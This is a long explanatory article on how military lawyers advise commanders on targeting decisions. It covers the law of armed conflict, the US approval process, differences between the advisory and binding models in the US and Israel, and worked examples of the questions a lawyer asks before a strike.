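# Military lawyers as a check on targeting decisions

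## How a strike is approved and where the lawyer sits

Military legal advisers are lawyers, most of them uniformed officers, whom armed forces assign to commanders. The United States calls them judge advocates or JAGs, while NATO and the United Kingdom call them LEGADs. Much of their work, such as contracts, claims and discipline, would be familiar to any large employer's lawyer. In operations they also advise on targeting, the staff work of choosing which people and objects to attack, and with what. They check whether proposed strikes comply with the orders that govern the operation and with the law of armed conflict, the rules on how war may be fought. This law is also called international humanitarian law or, in American manuals, the law of war. The commander then decides whether to strike, and in most armed forces the lawyer cannot veto that decision.

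American practice is the easiest to follow in detail, because the Pentagon has released much of its targeting doctrine and several former advisers have written about the job.

### The rules a strike has to meet

Distinction, the most basic rule, allows forces to aim attacks only at enemy fighters and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, sets out a two-part test for objects, drawn from treaty law. The object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school may meet the test while an enemy platoon is inside and fail it once the platoon leaves. The United States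 reads the first part broadly and counts helping an enemy sustain its war effort as a contribution, although the treaty definition does not mention this.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule allows some civilian harm and sets no numerical limit on it.

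Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to reduce civilian harm, such as checking the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, or giving a warning when the attack does not depend on surprise. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the strike if the target turns out to be unlawful.

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how force may be used. They apply in addition to the law and can be stricter, because they reflect policy as well as law. A strike that satisfies all three principles may still break the rules of engagement, for instance if the officer who ordered it lacked the authority. Lawyers help draft these rules, but DiMeglio (2013) points out in *Training Army Judge Advocates to Advise Commanders as Operational Law Attorneys* that the rules remain the commander's tool.

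### One strike, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into six phases, which overlap in practice. Suppose that a joint force commander, the officer in charge of forces from several services, wants to stop the enemy's tanks from moving, and that the tanks' fuel passes through a depot on the edge of a town.

The process starts with the commander, who states what the operation should achieve, ranks the kinds of target that matter, sets criteria for identifying them, and says which subordinates may validate targets or approve the target list. Lawyers are already involved at this stage. An air campaign is run from a headquarters called an air operations centre. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center*, judge advocates in the centre's strategy division review the commander's objectives and identify legal limits that could rule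 out a course of action. Paralegals assist them, but only the lawyers may give a legal opinion.

Target development comes next, and intelligence staff do most of it. They study the fuel supply as a system of wells, refineries, pipelines and stores, and look for the part that matters most and would take longest to repair. When the depot stands out, an analyst makes a target nomination, which is only a proposal, and opens an electronic folder for intelligence, operational and legal information about the depot. If the depot might also supply the town, or if analysts may have misread its function, the commander can ask the national intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional, and the commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies have doubts.

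A validation board or similar body then checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. If the depot passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on using cluster munitions there. Hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war belong on a separate no-strike list.

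All of this depends on knowing what the depot is. Positive identification is the finding, to the required level of certainty, that a person or object is a lawful target. Staff draw on visual recognition, electronic signals and other sensor data, and they check again before the attack. The lawyer works with the intelligence analysts on whether the evidence reaches "reasonable certainty". Huntley (2022) describes this standard in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, drawing on his time as a Navy lawyer advising special operations forces. However, DiMeglio notes that lawyers have not agreed on how certain an attacker has to be.

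Targeting specialists choose the weapon, a process they call weaponeering. They determine which munition would work, how many are needed and where each should land. For the depot, they might offer several solutions, ranked by effectiveness.

Each solution needs its own collateral damage estimate, a structured prediction of the harm the strike would do to civilians and civilian objects. Trained and certified staff produce it from intelligence, historical data and computer models of the weapon's effects. Huntley explains that the estimate is not designed to account for civilians who happen to pass through or for secondary explosions, and omitting those explosions is a serious gap when the target is full of fuel. The estimate informs the commander's judgement of proportionality but does not settle it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding a strike on casualty figures alone. The lawyer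 sits with the specialists during this work because advising on proportionality requires understanding both the expected harm and the purpose of the strike.

Approval then moves up to the commander. The service components (air, land, sea and so on) propose targets for the coming period, and the staff merge these into one draft list in order of priority. A joint targeting coordination board usually reviews the list, chaired by a deputy commander, the operations chief or a component commander. According to Huntley, such a board includes operations staff, targeting specialists, planners, logisticians, intelligence analysts, weather forecasters and judge advocates. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list. The officer with the power to approve a given strike is called its target engagement authority, and the rank required rises with the risk. If the expected collateral damage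 at the depot exceeds the limit set for the theatre, the proposal goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

In the air operations centre, planners turn the approved list into a daily order that matches aircraft to targets. Lawyers in the combat plans division review the targets, tactics and weapons while planners draft the order. Above them, the joint force's senior legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, reports directly to the commander, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Legal Support to Military Operations* (2016).

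There are more checks during execution. The flying unit plans its mission, and the operations staff confirm that the depot is still at the location listed in the folder and still worth striking. Judge advocates supporting the combat operations division follow events as they happen, and part of their job is to make sure the right authority has approved the strike. Afterwards the staff assess the damage, including any harm to civilians. If anyone suspects a violation of the law, the lawyers advise on preserving the evidence.

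### Deliberate, dynamic and self-defence strikes

The attack on the depot is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff plan a strike on a known target over days, weeks or months. Dynamic targeting takes minutes or hours and covers targets that staff find, or decide to strike, too late for that process. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets if they know about them early enough.

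A dynamic strike has six short steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing the target's location and identity. The "target" step includes most of what took weeks for the depot: validation, the check against the law and the rules of engagement, the choice of weapon, the collateral damage estimate and the approval. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly the whole sequence, with much less coordination. The work takes place in a strike cell or joint operations centre, where staff, including a lawyer, are on duty around the clock. The legal rules are the same as for a deliberate strike, but there is less detail behind each answer, and the choice of weapons and sensors is narrower because the commander can use only what is within reach.

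DiMeglio, who taught operational law at the U.S. Army's law school, gives the example of a battalion commander who phones a brigade's lawyer late at night because a drone is showing three men with shovels beside a road. Insurgents in the area bury bombs along the roads at night, but villagers also dig irrigation ditches then, to avoid the insurgents. Civilian cars are passing, no ground troops are near enough to check, and the men will probably leave within a few minutes. DiMeglio writes that the lawyer could reasonably advise for or against an attack.

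Most American strikes in recent years have been dynamic. Craig Jones, a geographer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021) that roughly 85 per cent of targets in the campaign against the Islamic State from 2014 were dynamic. He interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other personnel from the American and Israeli militaries. The full procedure, with its boards and lists, therefore applied to a minority of the strikes in that war.

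Strikes justified as self-defence are in practice a form of dynamic targeting with fewer restrictions. They respond to a hostile act against friendly forces or to demonstrated hostile intent, meaning conduct that gives reason to believe an attack is imminent. In Huntley's account, the staff often do not need a formal collateral damage estimate, though a specially trained soldier on the ground may make a rougher one. The highest-ranking person at the scene may call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. No lawyer is at the scene, but one is normally in the operations centre that coordinates the aircraft. Proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions still apply.

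American forces may also strike to defend a partner force, which they call collective self-defence. The Secretary of Defense or the President must first grant this authority, which then passes down through the rules of engagement. These strikes have been especially dangerous for civilians, notably in Syria, where there was often no American present to check the partner force's reports.

Lighter checks create an incentive to label strikes as self-defence. *The New York Times* reported that special operations personnel had done this to get around the normal process. Huntley calls the accusation troubling but cautions against treating the large number of such strikes as suspicious in itself, because planners can identify few targets in advance when the enemy has no bases or uniforms, and American troops who go out with local partners are exposed to attack.

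### How lawyers came to be in the room

One American judge advocate recalled that military lawyers in the Second World War were "far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger." Lawyers also had little part in targeting in Vietnam, where, according to Jones, they were literally locked out of the air control centres where officers chose targets.

The change began after American soldiers massacred more than 300 civilians at My Lai in 1968. The Army's investigation found that poor training in the laws of war was one of the causes, and a senior commander at the time described the lawyers' teaching as "abstract and academic". The Department of Defense then set up a law of war programme, which involved lawyers in military instruction and in drafting rules of engagement. Many Vietnam veterans believed that the law had restricted them and helped to lose the war. Lawyers won acceptance partly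 by showing them that many of those limits had been political, and that the law permitted more than commanders assumed.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 do not require states to give commanders lawyers. Canadian experts proposed such a requirement during preparatory talks between 1971 and 1973, according to *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978). In 1977 it became Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Conventions. Under the article, states must give commanders "at the appropriate level" access to a lawyer "when necessary", in peace as well as war, for advice on applying the Conventions and the Protocol and on how to instruct the troops in them.

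The article defines neither "necessary" nor "appropriate level". In *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, Dinstein (2021) reads it as a firm obligation with flexible terms, which lets each state choose the level. Armies once thought division headquarters was a low enough level for lawyers, but many now post them to brigades of a few thousand soldiers, and sometimes to smaller units that operate alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors the law of armed conflict, reports in *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces* (2021) that practice varies widely. Some states appoint advisers at nearly every level of command, some only at higher headquarters and military academies, and others call on them when needed. A state in any of these groups can argue that it complies. The article requires states to have lawyers available, but it does not require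 a commander to consult one before a particular strike.

The ICRC regards the rule as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. In its view, the rule also applies in civil wars, though armed groups have no duty to keep their own lawyers. The United States objects to much of the Protocol but accepts this article, and a Pentagon directive goes further by calling for qualified advisers at all levels of command.

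Lawyers first reviewed air targets systematically in the Gulf War of 1990–91, when lawyers at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa and in bunkers in Riyadh vetted planned strikes on Iraq. After 2001 the practice became permanent. The Combined Air Operations Center at Al Udeid in Qatar ran much of the air war over Afghanistan and Iraq, and American judge advocates and colleagues from other NATO states reviewed targets there day and night. One lawyer told Jones that he had advised on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone. The base eventually moved the lawyers' sleeping quarters closer, to within a few minutes of the operations floor.

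## Advice, objection and veto

When a commander asks whether a strike may go ahead, a lawyer can give five different answers that can all sound like "no" over a headset. The strike may be unlawful. It may be lawful but need approval from someone more senior. It may comply with the law but break the rules of engagement. It may be lawful but unwise. Or the lawyer may not know enough to advise. Each answer leaves the commander with different options.

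Strictly speaking, a legal objection is an adviser's stated view that a proposed strike would be unlawful or lacks the required authority. The term does not cover requests for more information or advice that a lawful strike would be a mistake, though a commander may be wise to heed both.

### Five answers to the same question

Huntley opens his account of targeting with a scene from the film *Eye in the Sky*. A commander has just lost the video feed from a small drone inside a building where terrorists are meeting. Its last pictures showed two suicide bombers preparing to record their final video. If the commander waits, they may leave for their targets, but a strike would probably kill or injure a young girl just outside. The commander calls in a lawyer, who says that someone higher in the chain of command must approve a strike likely to cause this much collateral damage.

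The lawyer's answer is about who may decide on the strike, and does not call it unlawful. Jones, in his article for the Lieber Institute, describes the film's lawyer as putting the brakes on the strike, and the answer does have that effect. But the strike can proceed as soon as an officer with the right authority approves it, even if the girl is still standing there.

To call the strike unlawful, the lawyer would have to conclude that it was disproportionate, or that the commander was not using a feasible way to spare the girl, such as a smaller weapon or a short wait. Disproportion would be hard to argue here, because two suicide bombers could kill many people. But if the lawyer did conclude that the strike was unlawful, even a general could not authorise it.

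Suppose the rules of engagement forbid any strike on a building when staff can see a child beside it. The law of armed conflict has no such absolute rule, so the strike might be lawful, but the commander would disobey orders by firing. A superior's approval helps only if that superior has the authority to change the rule or grant an exception. In practice, this case overlaps with those that need higher approval, because the same orders often set how much civilian harm a commander may accept without asking.

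The lawyer might also think the strike lawful and properly authorised but foolish, perhaps because pictures of a dead child would turn the town against the forces that fired. Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, expect lawyers to give such advice but to keep it separate from what the law requires. Otherwise the commander may wrongly believe that a strike is prohibited or, worse, treat a legal prohibition as optional. For example, The Jerusalem Post credits Itai Offir, Israel's chief military lawyer, with influence over directives to evacuate certain Iranian sites during the 2026 war with Iran. Israel had a legal right to attack the sites, but the collateral harm might have been unpredictable and highly visible.

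Finally, the video feed is gone, so the lawyer cannot tell whether the bombers are still inside, or who else is. Huntley says much of his own work at this point was asking how recent the intelligence was, how reliable the source was, and what "specific and articulable facts" tied a person to the enemy. Similarly, before treating a car driving miles away from friendly troops as a threat, he would want to know, for instance, whether anyone had intercepted a conversation about an attack, or whether the car had just left a known bomb factory.

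Inadequate information can affect a whole campaign as well as a single strike. According to an Israeli Army Radio report carried by Dawn, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, then Israel's chief military lawyer, wrote to the general leading the Southern Command that his forces were not adequately assessing how many civilians were in the areas they attacked in Gaza. Every collateral damage estimate there depended on those counts.

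A lawyer who says "I can't advise yet" is asking for more facts. If staff cannot establish with the required certainty that the target is lawful, the commander may not strike it, and the request becomes a legal objection. Huntley also faults the film for bringing the lawyer in moments before the strike. A lawyer who has sat through the planning already knows which facts are weak.

### How this differs from devil's advocacy

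A legal adviser owes the commander an honest opinion, which may well be that the strike is lawful, whereas a devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a plan whatever its merits. JINSA's *Attorneys at War*, a sympathetic magazine article on Israel's military lawyers, reports that the Israeli military prepared more than 4,000 "target cards" for planned strikes during the 50-day Gaza war of 2014, and that its lawyers ticked every one that met their standards.

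A lawyer's objection is informative in itself because the lawyer does not object to every strike. If a lawyer who approved the last thirty strikes objects to the next, the commander has reason to stop even before hearing the argument. A devil's advocate is expected to object, so the commander has only the arguments to weigh.

Lawyers cannot replace devil's advocates. According to the reviews of American airstrikes that Huntley summarises, civilian deaths resulted from missing or wrong information, made worse by confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. A lawyer who works from the same intelligence as everyone else can share the mistake and approve the strike in good faith. Huntley may expose a weak assumption by asking questions, but nobody has assigned him to argue that the men in the building are innocent.

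### Whose opinion prevails

Military lawyers (JAGs) have no veto in the American system. The usual formula is "JAGs advise; commanders decide". Baker and colleagues, all former senior military lawyers or judges, add that the commander decides between lawful options, a qualification that people often drop.

Cohen (2015), in *Submission to the International Commission of Inquiry*, reads a Pentagon directive as letting a commander ignore the lawyer's opinion in extreme circumstances, for crucial military reasons. This can only be a power to disagree with the lawyer, not to break the law, because the Pentagon's directive on the law of war, quoted in Just Security's *Can We Do This?*, requires compliance in all armed conflicts.

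Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, quotes a former American commander, crediting *The Economist*, as saying that the lawyer never forbids anything but says "You can do that, but here are the consequences", and that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander." The remark is accurate about who decides but misleading about legal advice, because it treats every objection as a warning about consequences. Sometimes the lawyer's job is to say that a strike is unlawful. The commander may overrule that opinion, but this does not settle whether the strike is lawful, and a court may later agree with the lawyer.

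Britain and the other NATO states appear to follow the advisory model. *Attorneys at War* describes lawyers in Western militaries generally as subordinate to the combat commanders they serve, except in Israel. General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe whom Baker and colleagues quote, recalls the same arrangement, in which the lawyer gives an opinion that "enables the commander, or suggests caution", and the commander decides. This is one American general's experience, not NATO doctrine.

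Israel formally gives its military lawyers more power. The clearest official account is *IDF Conduct of Operations during the 2014 Gaza Conflict*, a chapter of the Israeli government's *The 2014 Gaza Conflict*. Israel's military lawyers belong to a separate corps under the Military Advocate General, whom the defence minister appoints and who takes no orders from the chief of staff on legal matters. The corps' opinions bind the military, including on individual attacks, under a directive of the Attorney General that the Military Advocate General's opinion "determines the state of the law for all IDF authorities".

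For a planned strike on a building, the target card includes a binding opinion on whether the attack is lawful, along with any conditions. A senior commander then approves, suspends or cancels the strike. The commander may not order a strike that the lawyer has found unlawful, but may call off one that the lawyer has cleared, as commanders did in 2014. In fast ground combat there may be no legal opinion, and officers rely on training and standing orders.

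Cohen, an Israeli law professor, interviewed lawyers from the corps and found that they disagreed about their role. Some former advisers told him that it should be purely advisory. In the Gaza war of 2008–09, some rejected the idea that a lawyer should approve targets, while others were sure that this was their job. Yet he concludes that their advice had acquired a "de facto veto power", because commanders and politicians wanted legal cover. Israel's Supreme Court was willing to hear petitions about operations in progress, and officers feared arrest abroad. The form of the question also mattered, because a lawyer who could hedge in a long memorandum about a future operation was expected to answer yes or no when asked "can we bomb this building?"

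The lawyers' opinions formally bind Israeli commanders, and Cohen's interviews suggest that commanders mostly treated them as binding. But both accounts date from 2015, and both the government and Cohen had reason to portray the lawyers as strong. The government was defending its conduct of the war, and Cohen was arguing to a United Nations inquiry that good legal advice at home reduces the need for outside intervention.

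In September 2025, *Haaretz* reported that Tomer-Yerushalmi had warned the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, that the military could not lawfully order about a million people out of Gaza City unless it could guarantee adequate living conditions where they were going. Zamir ignored her position, according to a letter published by Verfassungsblog (2025) that cites the report. Israel National News, summarising the same report, adds that he met the responsible generals without her. The case concerned an evacuation, not a strike, and all these accounts rest on one newspaper's reporting. If that report is right, the military's most senior officer set aside a legal opinion that the rules made binding on him.

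### When the commander goes ahead anyway

A lawyer whom a commander ignores can take the matter to a more senior lawyer, who can raise it with a more senior commander. Cohen's interviewees consistently reported that they or their superiors in the corps always got the decision reversed. They also admitted to warning commanders directly that the commanders would face prosecution. This route works only if the commander has a superior who is willing to listen. Zamir had no military superior, which left only the government, the Attorney General and the courts to check him. Israel's Supreme Court has occasionally intervened. During a 2004 operation in Gaza, its president made the army negotiate with humanitarian groups over aid to civilians while the fighting continued.

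Baker and colleagues explain that, in the American system, each service's Judge Advocate General runs its legal corps and advises on administrative matters, but does not give operational advice to commanders in the field. An adviser in a strike cell would more naturally turn for help to the staff judge advocate at the next headquarters up, and eventually to the one who advises the four-star commander of the whole region.

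The lawyer can also put the objection in writing, as Tomer-Yerushalmi did in her letter about civilian numbers. A written objection records what the commander knew and when, so that the commander cannot later plead ignorance, and it gives investigators a starting point. American personnel must in any case report suspected violations through their chain of command. But a written record stops nothing unless somebody acts on it. In Israel the Military Advocate General is both the chief legal adviser and the chief prosecutor, an arrangement Cohen has criticised. The dual role makes a threat of prosecution credible, but it also means that the office which approved a strike may have to decide whether the strike was a crime.

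The last safeguard is the duty to refuse, which applies to everyone in the chain and matters most for those who would carry out the strike. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* explains that American personnel must refuse an order to violate the law of war if it is clearly illegal or they know it is. Otherwise they may presume that orders are lawful and need not screen them for doubtful legal points. Disobeying an unlawful order is not an offence, and a subordinate who obeys one cannot use the order as a defence if they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. The ICRC regards a similar duty to disobey as customary law, and Israeli law has its own version for manifestly unlawful orders, described as those over which a "black flag" waves.

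The word "clearly" excludes most of what lawyers and commanders argue about. Whether killing two bombers justifies killing a child is a matter of judgement, so the drone crew in the film could reasonably presume that an order to fire was lawful. That presumption holds only for people without specific knowledge to the contrary, so a lawyer's objection might change this if the crew heard it. But an opinion that the commander has rejected falls short of knowledge, and crews will often not hear the discussion.

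Even a clearly illegal order may be carried out. The Pentagon's own example of such an order is one to fire on the shipwrecked, and courts have convicted sailors for obeying orders of this kind since 1921. On 2 September 2025 American forces hit a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. According to *The Washington Post*, they then struck again and killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreck. The admiral in charge reportedly told people on the call that the men were still lawful targets because they could summon other traffickers to pick them up. *Unlawful Orders* rejects that reasoning and calls the reported order clearly unlawful, whether or not the United States was in an armed conflict with the traffickers.

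According to *Can We Do This?*, the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly advised that a commander who concludes that an order is unlawful could ask to retire. The head of US Southern Command reportedly retired early after objecting unsuccessfully to the boat strikes. An officer who retires avoids taking part, but the order remains in place for a successor.

### Is an adviser without a veto a check?

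One argument against counting legal advice as a check is that a check on power must be able to stop what the powerful person wants to do, and a lawyer without a veto cannot stop a strike. On this view, commanders will follow legal advice when doing so is easy and override it when they badly want the target, which is when a check matters most. The argument can be extended to claim that the lawyer's presence is harmful because it makes a strike appear legal. There is some support for this further claim. ISRF's *Almost divine power* (2021), an essay based on research among military lawyers, reports that commanders sometimes look to their advisers for something close to permission, or even for moral support.

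One reply to the opening premise is that a check can deter an act without making it impossible. Commanders answer for their decisions whatever their lawyers advise, and American war crimes law applies to them personally. A commander who strikes after being told that the strike is unlawful can no longer claim an honest mistake. Israel's experience in the 2006 Lebanon war fits this reply. The Winograd Commission, a government inquiry whose 2008 report the ICRC reproduces in translation, found that some actions did not go ahead because lawyers would not approve them. It found no case in which anyone acted after being told that the action was illegal. How far commanders elsewhere respond in the same way is an empirical question.

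The reply depends on a credible threat of prosecution. If a commander's superiors also want the strike and control whether anyone investigates, the extra risk is small. A lawyer's approval also makes a doubtful strike feel legally safer. The Winograd Commission noted that soldiers and politicians act on such approvals even when others regard the same acts as war crimes.

Defenders of the advisory model also argue that a veto would do harm by moving responsibility from the commander to the lawyer. The Winograd Commission feared this even from close legal advice during combat. It preferred to train commanders in the law beforehand, leave them to act, and investigate afterwards. Dinstein put the point more cynically in *Attorneys at War*, saying that once the lawyers have signed off, commanders "can always blame the attorneys if things go wrong." A practical objection is that proportionality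 is partly a military judgement, and Huntley warns lawyers against substituting their own views for those of the military experts.

But responsibility can shift to the lawyer even without a veto. Israel's Attorney General told the Winograd Commission that he had wanted lawyers to state the legal standard and leave others to apply it, but that neither the politicians nor the military would take on that responsibility. A binding opinion also need not absolve the commander, if it covers only whether the strike is lawful and the commander still decides whether to attack. The worry about responsibility is therefore a weak reason to reject a veto altogether, though it is a reason to keep one narrow.

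The sceptical argument does not hold in general, because its first premise is too strict, but it does describe what happens when nobody above the commander will enforce the law. A formal veto may not help much in that case, as the Gaza City evacuation suggests, because someone must also be willing to enforce a binding opinion.

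## What a lawyer checks before a strike

Lawyers who review a strike ask much the same questions whether or not their advice binds the commander. They ask what makes the target lawful, how the staff know this, who else is nearby, and whether a different weapon or time would spare those people. Then they consider whether the remaining harm is excessive and who has to approve the strike. Most of the facts come from intelligence analysts and weapons specialists, and the lawyer must judge whether those facts support a legal conclusion.

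### What makes the target lawful, and how do the staff know?

The legal basis for an attack determines what the staff need to establish. A military may attack members of the enemy's armed forces at any time because of their status, unless they have surrendered, been captured or been put out of action by wounds. It may attack civilians only while they are participating directly in the fighting. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide to the targeting rules in the 2026 war with Iran, counts driving weapons to fighters at the front as direct participation, but not general work in war production. If an analyst says that a man "supports" the enemy, the lawyer still needs to know what the man does and whether he is doing it now.

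Objects can be military by nature, like a tank, or by location, intended purpose or current use. A building that the enemy has stopped using becomes civilian again unless something suggests that the enemy will return. Just Security gives the example of the girls' school in Minab, Iran, which a Tomahawk missile hit on the first day of the war. The site had been a Revolutionary Guard facility many years before but was plainly civilian by the time of the strike, so even an accurate record of its past use could have misled an analyst about its current status.

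The lawyer asks how old the information is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the 2009 edition of their instruction on collateral damage, told commands to base their estimates on imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Such imagery may be recent enough to show whether a building is still standing, but the lawyer can learn little from it about who is inside today.

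The lawyer also asks where the information came from. Two reports may look like confirmation of each other and turn out to rest on the same informant. (A nomination made by software raises further questions about how the program reached it.)

The lawyer has no fixed percentage for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, question treating the required certainty as a single threshold. Under the American standard of "reasonable certainty," advisers judge case by case whether the evidence about a target is good enough.

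### Why asking is a form of challenge

Huntley asked analysts for "specific and articulable facts", a phrase American lawyers know from *Terry v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court's 1968 decision on police stops. That decision requires an officer to have more than a hunch.

If an analyst says only that a man is behaving like a bomb-maker, nobody else in the room can check that conclusion. Asked for facts, the analyst might say that the man has visited a certain house twice at night, and that an informant says the house contains explosives. The others can then see that the case depends on the informant, and can ask whether that informant has been right before or whether the man's brother lives in the house.

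The lawyer can ask the question without contradicting anyone or knowing more about bomb-making than the analyst does. Once it is asked, the person proposing the strike has to support the plan, whereas before, anyone with doubts had to speak up against it. Kurle, in *Lawyers provide operational advice to CAOC commanders*, quotes one of the lawyers at the American air operations centre in Qatar as saying, "We're not here to throw up road blocks". A question can still hold up a strike, because the identification is incomplete until someone answers it. Often the answer is good, and the commander goes ahead with firmer grounds.

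A lawyer's questions are less likely to expose an assumption that everyone shares. The reviews that Huntley discusses found that American personnel sometimes mistook unfamiliar civilian behaviour for hostility. In DiMeglio's example, staff who did not know why villagers dig at night could describe the men with shovels accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### A car on the road

A former officer told the *New York Times* that his task force read "hostile intent" so broadly that it could in some cases target a car driving miles from friendly troops, an example Huntley uses. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, an international manual that Huntley cites, requires the belief that an attack is imminent to be reasonable based on all the facts known at the time.

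Suppose a drone spots a car a few miles from an American outpost and heading towards it, and the troops there ask for a strike in self-defence. Huntley says he would ask about most of the facts below. The order in which they arrive and the lawyer's responses are illustrative.

At first the staff know only that the car is moving fast and carrying two men. That could describe attackers or civilians in a hurry, and the car's direction means little if the road leads to a village as well as the outpost. The lawyer says that nothing yet demonstrates hostile intent, and asks what else the analysts know about the car and whether the outpost can warn the driver or block the road.

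An analyst then reports that the same car has been carrying Islamic State fighters and supplies to and from the front line. This is good evidence that the enemy is using the car, and if it is carrying fighters or ammunition now, it may well be a lawful target. But it is weaker evidence of an imminent attack on the outpost. The lawyer could say that the staff may propose an ordinary dynamic strike, with a proper damage estimate and approval from the usual target engagement authority, but do not yet have a case for self-defence. Keeping these two grounds apart is one of the more useful things a lawyer can do here, because self-defence strikes face lighter checks.

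Next, somebody checks earlier footage and finds that the car left a known bomb factory half an hour ago. It could be a car bomb. The lawyer asks how the analysts know that the building is a bomb factory, whether anyone saw the men load the car, and whether other people use the same yard. The evidence for a car bomb is much stronger if bombers have previously driven from that building to American positions along this road than if cars leave the yard all day for the market.

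Finally, signals intelligence intercepts a call in which the men say they are on their way to attack the outpost. If the analysts can tie the call to this car, the lawyer can say that the staff reasonably believe an attack is imminent, and that the rules allow a strike in self-defence.

Precautions still matter, so the lawyer might ask whether the aircraft can fire on an empty stretch of road before the car reaches the village. If the car turns off and stops at a house, the men's attack may no longer be imminent. They may still be lawful targets as fighters, but the staff would need to justify the strike on that basis, find the right authority and check who is in the house.

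Huntley describes how a careful lawyer would handle the car, while the former officer describes a unit that apparently asked for less. Both may be accurate about their own operations rooms. The definition of hostile intent allows both approaches because it depends on what the people on duty find reasonable.

### Who else is there, and why this weapon?

Once the target is settled, the lawyer considers the risk to people nearby. Huntley would ask the weapons specialists whether another option could meet the commander's objective with less harm to civilians, and whether the commander could take further precautions. For the fuel depot on the edge of a town, a lawyer might ask why the staff chose a large bomb, why they are aiming at the tank nearest the houses, and whether the strike could wait until the day shift has gone home.

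The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by a classified version, describes several ways to reduce harm. Crews can set the fuse so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target, and the ground or the target absorbs fragments. Planners can use a solid building or a rise in the ground as a shield, or move the aim point away from nearby houses, though moving it too far may leave the target intact. They can also recommend a direction of attack, but crews may treat this as optional unless the weapon solution depends on it. The lawyer can ask about all of these but has to rely on specialists to say which would work.

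An attacker first considers precautions and then evaluates the proportionality of the harm still expected, according to Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*. A strike that causes little harm compared with its advantage can therefore still be unlawful if the attacker passed up a feasible way to achieve the same thing with less harm.

The main evidence on expected harm is the collateral damage estimate. In the 2015 method, staff marked a hazard area around the target, using a radius for each weapon that allowed for the weapon's effects and for errors in aiming and in locating the target. If the area contained no civilian objects, the estimate was "low" and the analysis stopped. Otherwise, it was "high" and staff moved to the next of five levels, each with tighter restrictions on the weapon. Staff predicted a number of casualties only at the fifth level.

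"Low" sounds more reassuring than it is. At the first three levels it meant a risk of serious wounds below 10 per cent for an unprotected person standing in the open at the edge of the hazard area. The method also left out a good deal:

- **Passers-by.** Watching the area beforehand can reveal a weekly market, but not a family that happens to drive past.
- **Secondary explosions.** The instruction says that staff cannot consistently measure or predict these, and tells commanders to keep the extra risk in mind.
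- **Weapons that go wrong.** The method assumed that the bomb would work as designed and that the crew would deliver it as planned.
- **Flying debris.** Experience had shown that debris thrown out by a blast was a significant danger to civilians, but nobody had worked out how to model it.

The instruction did not require this kind of estimate for direct-fire guns of up to 105 millimetres on aircraft, because the danger comes more from where the rounds scatter than from the size of each explosion. It calls the rougher estimates that troops or aircrews make in the field a "degraded mode". Moving targets were even harder to assess, since the staff had to predict how close the target would be to other people when the weapon arrived, not when the commander approved the shot.

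The estimate's largest omission is the possibility that the target has been misidentified. If the two men in the car are farmers, the estimate will not count them as civilian casualties, because the staff have already classified them as the enemy. A footnote in the instruction cites feedback from operations that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. An estimate of zero civilian deaths is therefore not evidence that the people in the car are fighters.

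There is also little public evidence about how accurate the estimates are, even for the harm they are meant to cover. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the model if it systematically underestimates casualties, and for improving it where false concern about casualties holds back lawful strikes. A lawyer on the operations floor cannot correct the model, but can know what it omits and ask whether there is fuel in the building or how busy the road usually is at that hour.

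A strike can cause harm well outside the blast radius. Just Security's guide to the Iran war notes that destroying a power plant can cut off water and medical care, and that a commander has to weigh reasonably foreseeable indirect effects like these. If a depot chosen as a target also supplies the town's ambulances, the lawyer should make sure that somebody has considered the effect on them.

### Is the harm excessive, and who must approve?

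A proportionality check weighs a strike's expected incidental harm against its expected military advantage. Stopping an armoured division for a week counts for more than delaying a few trucks, and killing a senior commander can justify more incidental harm than killing a junior fighter. But the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values", according to the Pentagon's law of war manual, as quoted by Just Security. The attacker must make the comparison in good faith, using the information reasonably available beforehand.

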